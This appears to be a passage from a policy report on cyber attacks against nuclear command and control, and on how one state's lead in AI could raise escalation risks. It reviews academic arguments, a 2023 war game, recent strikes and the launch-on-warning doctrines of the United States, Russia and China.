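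Russia's cyberattack of 24 February 2022 is an example of such an attack spreading, although nobody has reported that it affected nuclear communications. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the satellite and were presumably the target, but the damage spread across Europe, and a German company lost its remote connection to some 5,800 wind turbines. In May the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia but did not respond with force.

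Governments' restraint after the Viasat attack is weak evidence about nuclear risk, because the satellite was unharmed, Viasat could replace the modems, and no government had reason to think its nuclear forces were in danger. The spread of the damage is more informative, because the attackers had months to plan and a clear military purpose, and they still disrupted wind farms in a country that was not at war.

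### Spying or preparing to attack

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, extended his argument to network intrusions. The owner of a damaged satellite knows that somebody has attacked it, but the victim of an intrusion may not be sure. A spy who wants to know whether a rival is preparing its missiles may break into the same network through the same flaw as an attacker who wants to disable them, so a defender who finds an intruder has to guess which one it is.

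Examining an intruder's software to learn its purpose can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the defender proves that the program can only collect data, the intruder could return with something destructive until the defender finds and closes the flaw that let it in. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, adds that an intruder's purpose can change without any outward sign. There is some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 began as spies.

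Spying alone can also frighten a state, because launcher locations are useful mainly to someone who might attack the launchers. A state never learns whether the netting over its launchers fooled a satellite, but if it finds a spy program in its command network, it knows that one of its defences has failed.

Acton describes two other ways a state could wrongly conclude that a rival is attacking its nuclear forces. Malware meant for a conventional network may spread into a nuclear one, or the state may blame its rival for a third party's intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, US officials discovered intruders in military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

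*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* also gives reasons why a government might not respond with force. It might decide that the intruder could do little harm or that, even if the threat was serious, fighting would do more harm than the intrusion. It might also use the discovery as a pretext for an attack it already wanted to make. Acton's account applies only to a government that strikes mainly because the intrusion frightened it. The study found that the United States had recognised the danger of such a misreading in its policies, but found no sign that China had studied it carefully.

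A state that fears an invisible attack learns little from seeing no signs of one. Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack on its command system at 20 per cent. If it expects nine in ten attacks to leave visible signs and it sees none, it should lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. If it expects only one in ten to leave signs, it should lower its estimate only to 18 per cent. This is why Acton thinks a state could raise a false alarm merely because it believes a rival is highly skilled at hacking.

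It is hard to say whether Russian leaders hold such a belief. Acton quotes three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who thought Russia's isolated command systems were probably safe from cyber attack. But another prominent Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" for nuclear forces.

### Attacks on nuclear-related targets since 2024

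In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of Russia's early-warning radar stations, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. They appear to have done some damage at Armavir. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia used the stations to watch Ukraine's drones and missiles, which would make this an incidental attack in Acton's sense. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned that Russia might think its ability to deter the United States was in danger. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine already listed attacks of this kind as possible grounds for doing so.

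Two attacks in 2025 also hit or came close to nuclear forces. On 10 May, during a short conflict with Pakistan, India struck Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, a minister then denied that it had met, and the two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day. On 1 June, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to destroy Russian long-range bombers at their bases. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Russia responded with more conventional attacks.

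These cases show that an attack on a nuclear system does not always lead to nuclear war. They are a weaker test of Acton's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia could have suspected that the drones were part of an American plan, since the United States was arming Ukraine. Its restraint suggests that it did not, or that it had enough other sensors to wait. The Indian strike is closer to Acton's scenario because both countries have nuclear weapons, but it was a single strike in a four-day conflict.

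Four attacks are also too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each was an independent test, four attacks without nuclear use are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as 53 per cent per attack. Nobody believes the risk is close to that high, but the reasons for believing it is lower have to come from other evidence.

### Reasons to expect less escalation

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory itself. They point out that states have often used dual-capable weapons in war without causing a nuclear war. They also call "use it or lose it" false logic, because a state that fires its nuclear weapons to avoid losing them invites a far worse attack in return and may do better to lose them. This is a good objection to the idea of a panicked all-out launch, but a weaker one to Talmadge and Acton, who mainly expect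 a threatened state to use one or a few nuclear weapons to frighten the attacker into stopping.

Kroenig and Massa also suggest that shared systems may help deter attack. An enemy might leave a satellite alone because it carries nuclear warning as well as conventional data. Acton and his Chinese co-authors think China may keep its forces mixed partly for this reason, although separating them would also be awkward for the missile force that runs both. Sharing deters an enemy only if it knows about the nuclear role and believes an attack could have nuclear consequences. It is therefore hard to argue both that shared systems deter attack and that attacking them is safe.

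Research on past cyber operations gives more direct grounds for optimism. Schneider reviews studies of real cases, war games and surveys. None found that cyber operations made crises more violent, and some found that they calmed crises. The libertarian Cato Institute likewise concluded that cyber operations had not led to escalation, though it warned that looser American rules for offensive operations could change this. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes most cyber operations as political warfare that stays below the threshold of armed conflict.

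Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that this pattern exists because cyber attacks are hard to plan, unreliable and limited in the harm they do. Their secrecy also gives governments time to calm down and room to avoid a public response. But Lonergan makes an exception for a narrow set of conditions in which conventional and nuclear systems depend on each other, and most of the optimistic evidence comes from outside those conditions. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes a similar limit on its own evidence, since the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed cyber weapons in the mid-2000s.

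Schneider considers large and varied sensor networks hard to blind, and such networks should also make the loss of any one satellite less alarming. But she regards the few centres that process the data for both conventional and nuclear missions as tempting targets, even in a limited conventional war. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, adds that the Pentagon's move to large numbers of small satellites may neglect the needs of nuclear missions.

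Small satellites also share a weakness: most fly in low orbits without protection against the radiation from a nuclear explosion. Russia is working on a nuclear-armed satellite that could quickly disable or degrade thousands of others, according to a US intelligence report described in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). SpaceNews cites another report's estimate that a single nuclear explosion at high altitude would destroy most unprotected satellites in low orbit within weeks or months. Few states would detonate a nuclear weapon to win a conventional war, so large constellations still help in the situation Acton describes.

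### What changes when one side can enter many networks

Schneider's reassurance about sensors depends on how hard it is to find a separate flaw in each type. AI is making those flaws much easier to find, although getting into an isolated network remains hard. An AI-leading power might therefore blind several kinds of sensor at once in a conventional war, while a less capable attacker would have blinded only one. The state lagging in AI would then face the simultaneous losses that worry Talmadge.

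More intrusions also mean more chances of discovery. If a defender on alert has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given intruder during a crisis, the chance of finding at least one is 14 per cent when the attacker is in three networks and 79 per cent when it is in 30. AI could make intruders harder to find, but halving the chance of finding each one would still leave a 53 per cent chance of discovery across 30 networks. Bringing that back to 14 per cent would require cutting the chance for each intruder to 0.5 per cent. Most of the 30 networks might have no nuclear role, but a defender who finds one intruder has to consider whether there are others in networks that do.

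Faster preparation for cyberattacks could make an intrusion discovered during a crisis look more threatening. In 2020 *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* assumed that serious preparation took months or years, so an intruder discovered during a crisis had probably arrived long before it. The study noted that an intrusion that began during the crisis could be a sign that the intruder meant to use it soon. If AI shortens preparation to days, more intrusions will begin during crises, including those by spies who only want to know whether the laggard is about to attack.

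A state's lead in AI may also cause its rival to blame it for ordinary faults. A communications link might have a 2 per cent chance of failing by accident on a given day, and a 50 per cent chance of failing if somebody is attacking the network. Officers who thought an attack only 1 per cent likely should raise their estimate to 20 per cent when the link fails. If they already thought it 20 per cent likely, because they knew how good the other state's AI was, they should raise it to 86 per cent. Acton notes that operators may also be tempted to blame a foreign hacker if their superiors would otherwise blame them.

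AI could reduce some of these risks. An attacker could use it to map the laggard's networks more accurately and stay out of the nuclear ones, and the laggard could use its own models to work out quickly what an intruder's software does. But the attacker would have to choose to stay out, and could not easily prove to the laggard that it had. The laggard might reasonably doubt a finding that the software was harmless, because its models would be weaker than those the attacker used to write it.

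## Why a secret means of attack tempts its holder

A state that finds a way into a rival's NC3 has a strong reason to keep it secret, because the rival would fix the vulnerability if it knew. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that this secrecy can itself cause a nuclear war. They worry that a victim unaware of the intrusion will go on making threats it can no longer carry out. This concerns them more than what a victim might do after discovering an intrusion, which is what Acton and many other writers worry about.

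### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

Most weapons lose some of their value when the enemy learns about them, but nuclear weapons lose very little, because an enemy that knows exactly how many missiles it faces still cannot stop them all. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, yet it paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases. Each superpower could therefore estimate how much damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, and the two estimates roughly agreed. Gartzke and Lindsay think this agreement, along with fear, helped keep Cold War crises from becoming wars.

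Cyber weapons, by contrast, lose most of their value once they are revealed. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A software flaw that nobody else knows about can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market, but is worth almost nothing once someone publishes it. This makes such a weapon hard to use as a threat, because the target will take a vague warning for a bluff and can use a convincingly detailed one to find and repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Other surprise attacks have a milder version of this problem. Japan could not have used its plan to attack Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States would have moved its fleet.

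A secret means of attack may not work for long, which also gives its holder a reason to act soon. If ordinary updates and repairs have a 5 per cent chance each month of closing the attacker's way in, the chance that it will still be open after two years is only 29 per cent. A government that has access during one crisis cannot count on having it in the next.

The rest of the argument comes from a standard theory of why states fight. War is costly, so two states that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on similar terms instead. They may fail to settle if they expect different outcomes and neither can safely show the other what it knows. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that nuclear forces have never been fully transparent, since mobile launchers are hard to count. But each side has usually been roughly right about whether the other could retaliate, and a hidden attack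 on NC3 makes one side badly wrong about whether retaliation is possible.

### A bargaining example

Suppose an AI-leading power and a laggard both claim a territory that each values at 100 points. In a war, the leading power would take the territory but would lose 1,000 points if the laggard retaliated. The laggard would lose 1,000 points in the war whether or not it retaliated.

At first, both governments think the laggard would have a 50% chance of being able to retaliate. War is then worth 100 − 500 = −400 points to the leading power, which would rather give up all the territory than fight. The laggard can work this out, so it demands the whole territory, and the leading power gives in.

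Now the leading power secretly gains an exploit, a working means of using a flaw in the laggard's NC3, and believes it cuts the chance of retaliation to 2 per cent. War is now worth 100 − 20 = 80 points to the leading power, so it will fight rather than accept less. The laggard does not know about the exploit and still demands everything. Each government has what looks like a good reason to stand firm, so they go to war, although a split of 85 to 15 would have been better for both.

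| | No exploit | Secret exploit | Exploit revealed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation, as the leading power sees it | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Value of war to the leading power | −400 | +80 | −400 |
| Laggard's demand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outcome | Leading power gives way | War | Leading power gives way |

The leading power could avoid the war by proving that it has the exploit, but the laggard would then repair the flaw and repeat its demand. Announcing the exploit without proof would not help, because a government without one could make the same claim.

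The example depends on a very effective exploit. With these numbers, war is attractive to the leading power only if it estimates the chance of retaliation at below 10 per cent. In the earlier example, the attack on eight routes with a shared flaw left that chance at 28 per cent. War would then be worth −180 points, and a leading power that knew this would still give way. But it acts on its own estimate, so if its officials put the chance at 2 per cent when it is really 28, it will choose a war that it should expect to leave it worse off.

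The laggard becomes more careful if it suspects that the leading power has an exploit. It can demand everything and risk a war, or demand 15 and be safe whether or not the exploit exists. The safe demand is better once the laggard puts the chance of a working exploit above about 8 per cent. A well-known lead in AI could easily raise the laggard's estimate that far, so the leading power might gain most of the territory without having an exploit. Gartzke and Lindsay likewise think that a reputation for skill in hacking may deter some challenges, and that states unsure of their own deterrent may become more cautious. But they expect most states to underestimate how vulnerable they are.

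### What the target knows

Gartzke and Lindsay sort crises involving cyberattacks on nuclear command and control by whether the attacker got in, whether the target noticed, and whether it could repair the damage in time.

| | NC3 intact | NC3 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Bluff, or pressure to use weapons before losing them | Coercion, or pressure to use weapons before losing them |
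| Target detects an intrusion and repairs it | Worsening hostility | Worsening hostility |

A target that finds damage it cannot yet repair at least knows that it is in a weak position. It may make concessions, although it can go back on them once its engineers restore the system. It may also fire while it still can, especially if its leaders are willing to take risks. A false alarm can have the same effects. After a repair, both sides again agree on what each could do to the other, but the target has learned that its rival was preparing to disarm it.

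The secrecy can also mislead allies. A country that relies on another's nuclear protection may provoke an enemy without knowing that the protection no longer works. If the protector has the secret advantage, its ally may be alarmed by risks that seem reckless, because it doesn't know why the protector is so confident.

Two strong states are the safest pair, because each is hard to penetrate and likely to notice an attempt. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a strong state and a weak one the most dangerous pair, and their main example is the United States and North Korea. The strong state can probably penetrate the weak one's systems undetected, and the weak state's small arsenal makes disarming it look feasible. A lead in AI could turn two strong states into an unequal pair. In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay described the danger of nuclear war as minuscule. They thought cyber attack on NC3 raised it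 slightly, and that even a slight increase mattered given what such a war would do.

### When states reveal what they have

A government can choose to reveal a military capability that depends on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recommends basing that choice on how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the enemy could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to regain part of the ability it had lost.

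They contrast this with the Korean airliner that Soviet air defences shot down in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Such intercepts were useful, but the United States had other sources, and Soviet air defence, a powerful bureaucracy, would resist an expensive change to its procedures. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) extends the argument to long peacetime rivalries and finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they can duplicate and that the enemy may struggle to counter.

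By these tests, a state should hide an exploit against NC3, because the exploit is hard to replace and the target can often easily fix the flaw once it knows about it. Green and Long cite Canopy Wing, the American plan to disrupt Soviet command, as a clear case for concealment. AI could weaken the first reason. A state that could find a new flaw within weeks might be willing to reveal one, even if that meant losing it, to prove that it had others, and the laggard would then know it was in a weak position. But arranging a new way into an isolated network would still take a long time.

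A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had stealth aircraft, but apparently fed it false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*) recommends the same approach for weapons in general. It suits stealth better than cyber attack, because knowing that the aircraft existed was not enough to let the Soviet Union detect them by radar, whereas a laggard that learns its launch orders can be blocked can start checking and replacing equipment without knowing where the flaw is.

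Secrecy also causes problems for the holder. Holmes notes that forces can seldom practise realistically with a weapon they have to hide, so it may fail when they need it. Green and Long add that very few officials know about all of a government's secret programmes, and those few are very busy. Even in classified war games, many players learn nothing about how a secret weapon works and have to trust that it does. One American game designer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". A president deciding whether to rely on an attack on a rival's NC3 might know little more than those players.

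### The 2023 war game

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game that tested how people behave when they hold such a weapon or face one. In total, 580 players in 115 teams played the same game at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, at events in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. Each team of four to six players acted as a cabinet, with a head of state, a defence minister and other advisers, and wrote a plan for responding to a crisis. Each player then filled in a survey about their reasons.

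Each team governed "Our State", which faced the equally powerful "Other State". Both had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and vows to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

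The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. The exploit card described a new way for the team to attack Other State's NC3. The attack had "a high probability of success", would cut off Other State's ability to launch for an unknown time, and would be fairly covert. It was unclear how long the team's access would last. The vulnerability card said in nearly the same words that Other State could do this to the team, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem. Teams without an exploit received a card saying that they had no access to Other State's NC3.

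The design tested three competing predictions. The oldest is that fear leads to pre-emption. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, and two co-editors warned in 1987 that the superpowers could become so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. If so, the teams with a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous. The second is that uncertainty makes people careful, so those teams should have been restrained. The third is that misplaced confidence leads to risk-taking, so the teams with an exploit should have taken the greatest risks.

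| Cards | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked rival's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (with the row below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (with the row above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had an exploit. Only 97 teams played that scenario, so the percentages represent about five teams with only an exploit and about three with both. If exploits had made no difference, the chance that all eight teams would have held one would be below 1 per cent. This is the study's firmest result. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, more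 than a quarter of the time. The differences in the first column could also easily be due to chance.

The exploit encouraged teams to attack in other ways. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans. Of these, 39 included a cyber attack on NC3, and about half of those also planned other attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, such as air strikes or raids by special forces. One team with only an exploit intended to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. This is close to what Gartzke and Lindsay had feared, that the holder of a temporary advantage would feel pressed to attack further before losing it.

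Players most often said they had used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. That may be true of a cyber attack that stays secret, but this one could hardly have stayed secret once the air strikes began.

### Confidence in the exploit

Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident. The high rate of use does not prove this on its own, because the card described the exploit as likely to work. Giving players a card about a weapon also encourages them to use it.

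Stronger evidence is that players read two almost identical cards differently, tending to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Several teams planned to repair their own NC3, although the card said it was unclear how. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, and many made it central, even though their cards said they had no such access. The cards may have suggested the idea, but the teams decided for themselves that it would work.

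Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that when she began this research, she expected uncertainty to be the greater danger. She also worries that AI systems tend to make their users feel confident. If officials use one to judge whether an attack on NC3 will work, it might strengthen a belief they already hold too firmly. The games, which began in 2018, did not test this because players had no AI adviser.

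In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that were also vulnerable. Some players held back to save the exploit for later, and others because they feared retaliation or unintended effects. Mutual vulnerability seems to have deterred cyber attack while the stakes were moderate, but it no longer did once Other State had invaded. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability reasoned that its own NC3 was probably compromised and that it had to attack Other State's to gain time.

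### Why vulnerability brought restraint

No team that had only a vulnerability launched its weapons, though such teams might have been expected to do so while they still could. In the second scenario they were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Asked how the vulnerability had affected their plans, 60 per cent of players on these teams in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

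The surveys suggest several reasons. Some players doubted that a launch order would get through, which makes a first strike as unreliable as a second one. Others felt that they could no longer make convincing threats, and one had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Gartzke and Lindsay had allowed for this reaction, suggesting that a state that knows it is weak may prefer to settle. Many players also refused on principle to use nuclear weapons first. Some teams with an exploit shared this reluctance, and one removed its head of state, who wanted a nuclear attack.

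Many vulnerable teams tried to make retaliation independent of the network instead of striking first. They gave lower commanders authority to launch or planned for automatic retaliation, and some wanted Other State to know this so that it would lose confidence in its exploit. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, so a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this behaviour with quotations from the plans but do not report how common it was, so this evidence is weaker than the figures on nuclear use. The behaviour is consistent with that of several real governments, which have delegated authority or prepared automatic systems because they feared losing their command.

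### How well the results apply to real states

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cards extreme because earlier studies had found little reaction to cyber operations, and they wanted to give any effect the best chance to appear. They say that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. The results therefore show what people do when they believe an attack is nearly perfect, but do not show how often a government will have one. A real leader could still believe an attack was nearly perfect if advisers described a secret programme too favourably.

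There was also no live opponent. Each team made one plan for each scenario, and nobody told it whether the exploit had worked or how Other State had reacted, so players who trusted the exploit too much faced no consequences. This probably made attacking look easier than it would in a real crisis, where a failed first attempt would be a warning. But many teams wrote plans that depended on how Other State responded, so they were at least thinking about an opponent. Players also understood the scenario well, with 97.5 per cent answering questions about it correctly, against 73 per cent of people who read the same material in a survey.

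Only about 15 per cent of players described themselves as experts on cyber matters and 16 per cent as experts on nuclear ones, and 71 per cent were American. Expertise made little difference. In the second scenario, 58 per cent of teams with a nuclear expert attacked Other State's NC3 and 12 per cent used nuclear weapons, compared with 62 per cent and 9 per cent of all teams. But most of these experts had never advised a head of government in a crisis, and a few hours of play cannot reproduce the fear of killing millions of people.

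The most important limit in applying the game to an AI-leading power and a laggard is that its two states were equal apart from the cards. A team with only an exploit resembles the leading power, and a team with only a vulnerability resembles the laggard, but each had a full range of nuclear forces and a conventional military as good as its rival's. The researchers asked players what they would have done against a stronger or weaker opponent. In every case, at least 40 per cent said they would have used more cyber operations. Players were answering a hypothetical question about a hypothetical crisis, but their answers suggest that inequality would not make the exploit less tempting.

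A real laggard might not show the same restraint. The vulnerable teams in the game could fight on with conventional forces as strong as the invader's, but a state that was also losing the conventional war would have fewer alternatives. Schneider thinks North Korea would need only a small nudge to use nuclear weapons first if it feared for its command system. She points out that North Korea threatened in its 2022 nuclear law to strike pre-emptively if it judged an attack on important strategic targets to be near. Her game gives little support for this view, but it did not include a state like North Korea.

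### The maritime games

Schneider's next series of games, the *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2021), addressed some of these limits. It ran until 2023 and tested whether the structure of an early-warning network affects nuclear stability, and whether cyber flaws in the nuclear forces themselves do. Such flaws are closer to a hidden defect in a missile or submarine than to a blocked launch order. According to the Hoover Institution, she held the games in several countries to compare how people from different cultures respond.

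In the maritime game, the two states dispute an island halfway between them, and Other State may be moving nuclear missiles onto its half. The Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2023), a briefing for players, shows that the game has two linked moves and that its organisers play the opponent. A team can therefore see how the opponent reacts to its first plan before writing its second, which teams in the earlier game could not do. The two states are again nearly equal, so the maritime games, like the earlier game, do not show how an AI-leading power and a laggard would behave.

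No results on nuclear use from the maritime series appear to have been published. Schneider's 2026 article still relies on the 2023 study for its evidence about overconfidence. Any future results will need careful reading, because the briefing includes a sample plan that puts nuclear forces on alert, gives their commanders authority to launch, and orders cyber attacks on satellites linked to Other State's early warning. The plan only illustrates how to fill in the form, but players who had just read it may have been more likely to choose the same measures.

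## Launching on warning for fear of losing command

Players in the 2023 war game who knew their NC3 was vulnerable mostly became more restrained about nuclear weapons. Even so, a government that expects to lose its command links early in a war has a reason to hurry, because its orders must reach the weapons before the links fail. The usual way to hurry is to launch on warning, which means retaliating after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive.

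### How fear for the links creates a deadline

Suppose that a laggard has 100 missiles in silos and 50 on submarines, each with one warhead, and that an enemy's first strike would destroy 95 of the silo missiles. If the leaders wait until the strike is over, they can still retaliate with 55 warheads. But if they also see a 70 per cent chance of permanently losing contact with all their forces during the strike, waiting carries the same chance that they can never order the use of any of the 55. An order sent in the first minutes, while the links still work, could reach all 150 missiles.

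The fear of losing command makes the order to the submarines as urgent as the order to the silos. Leaders can use radar to estimate when the warheads will arrive, but they have no way to know when a hidden program will shut down a command post, so a cautious planner would assume it could happen at any moment.

The leaders in this example may be too pessimistic, since cyber and electronic attacks alone are unlikely to cut the links permanently. But leaders act on what they believe, and a rival's large lead in AI makes the pessimistic estimate harder to dismiss.

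### Pre-emption, launch on warning and riding out an attack

| | When the order goes out | What has to work | What happens if leaders are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-emption** | Before the rival launches | Links to the forces | They start a nuclear war that the rival may not have planned |
| **Launch on warning** | After detection, before the warheads arrive | Sensors, processing hubs, command posts and links, all within the flight time | They start a nuclear war over a false alarm |
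| **Riding out** | After the warheads explode | One surviving authority and one link, at any later time | They may find that they can no longer retaliate |

American officials usually speak of "launch under attack", a looser term that can also cover a launch after the first explosions.

Pimpale notes that launch on warning succeeds only once the missiles have flown far enough away to escape the incoming warheads, and that a long enough delay at any earlier step makes it fail.

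Launch on warning is an odd remedy for a fear of cyber attack, because it depends on more computers than riding out an attack does and leaves no time to repair them. It helps only if the command links fail after the sensors have detected the missiles, but an AI-leading power planning a disarming strike would presumably try to disrupt the links first.

A laggard that understood this might treat the failure of its communication links as warning of an attack. If it launched on that evidence before the rival had fired anything, it would be carrying out a pre-emptive strike, even if its leaders thought they were retaliating.

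### The American position

The United States has long been able to launch on warning but has said it prefers not to. According to Pimpale's history, American planners were considering the idea by 1959. The following year, the National Security Council's Planning Board recommended waiting for confirmation of a nuclear explosion, because nobody can recall a missile. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan kept the policy of not relying on an irrevocable launch on warning, but wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". A senior White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm "actual detonations before retaliating".

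The most recent public guidance is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). It states that the country can launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, and that the Pentagon must keep reducing any pressure to launch in those conditions. Yet silo missiles remain on daily alert, which preserves the option to launch under attack. Mount and Kristensen (2024) note in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* that the public report summarises a classified document.

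A president's decision is less certain than either the capability or the policy. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that the United States would still wait for an explosion before launching its silo missiles, but his best evidence is nearly 30 years old. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts believe prompt launch was the leading option during the Cold War and that planners designed the command system for it.

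American officials have also warned against attacks on NC3 itself. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant" non-nuclear attack, but it did not define "significant". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes the passage, whose examples include attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. The 2024 report does not repeat the list, but it defines a strategic attack broadly enough to include a crippling cyber attack on NC3.

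### The Russian position

Paragraph 19 of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (President of the Russian Federation, 2024) lists Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons. One is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. Another is enemy action against important state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". In 2024 Vladimir Putin added a condition based on reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that then cross the Russian border.

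The conditions on missile warning and on disrupted retaliation both date from the 2020 version. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* reports that they were new to formal policy, although Putin and other officials had hinted at them before. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, likewise found little new in substance. One difference in wording between the English versions of the 2020 and 2024 texts probably comes from the translators. CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), an informal English translation, says that the loss of the infrastructure "could lead to" disruption, which seems a lower bar than "would disrupt" in 2024, but the Arms Control Association's quotation from the 2020 text already has "would".

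The condition on disrupted retaliation does not specify the means of attack, so it could cover malware or jamming as well as a bomb. It can also be met even if the enemy has launched no missiles, which leaves room for pre-emption. The missile-warning condition does not require confirmation that the missiles carry nuclear warheads, presumably because nobody could confirm this in time.

None of this commits Russia to launch. The conditions only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, the president makes the decision, and the policy lists keeping adversaries uncertain among its principles. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine struck its warning radars in 2024. Johnson argues in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy* that Russia must have secret operational guidance and would never publish it. The public text is therefore better evidence of what Moscow wants its rivals to fear than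 of what its officers would do.

Russia's ability to launch on warning has improved since Soviet times. According to Pimpale, Soviet planners generally preferred to ride out an attack before retaliating. They trusted their silos to survive the inaccurate American missiles of the 1970s, they had mobile launchers, and their radars would have confirmed an attack too late. Russia's newer radars cover every approach but still give little warning time, and only six of a planned ten early-warning satellites are in service. Pimpale takes the 2024 wording to mean that launch on warning is now official policy, but he doubts that Russia would necessarily follow it. His reading goes further than the text does.

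### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is building the ability to launch on warning almost from scratch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) calls this "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert from thousands of kilometres away. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, and it has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos.

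If an alert comes four minutes after launch, a government has about 26 minutes left of a 30-minute missile flight. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and takes ten minutes, the government has six. It could hardly confirm the attack by radar, hold a discussion among its leaders and send the order in that time, even if every communications link worked.

The Pentagon says only that China "probably made progress" towards this capability, and expects training to continue for the rest of the decade. Outsiders cannot observe the purpose of a drill. *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a blog post on the previous edition of the Pentagon's report, makes this point about an earlier practice launch, which the Pentagon had discussed under the heading of launch on warning. The heading suggests how American intelligence interpreted the launch but does not prove what the crews were practising.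 Corruption may also have weakened the force, and the Pentagon mentions malfunctioning lids on missile silos.

A Chinese military text that Pimpale quotes says China "can" retaliate after confirming an enemy launch and before the warheads explode. In principle, this is consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have fired. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would break that promise while believing it was keeping it. "Can" describes an option, so the text does not show that Chinese leaders would choose it.

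### False alarms

In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and commanders briefly thought the Soviet Union was jamming them. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in a nighttime phone call that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he received a second call saying it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the training tape or the faulty chip caused it.

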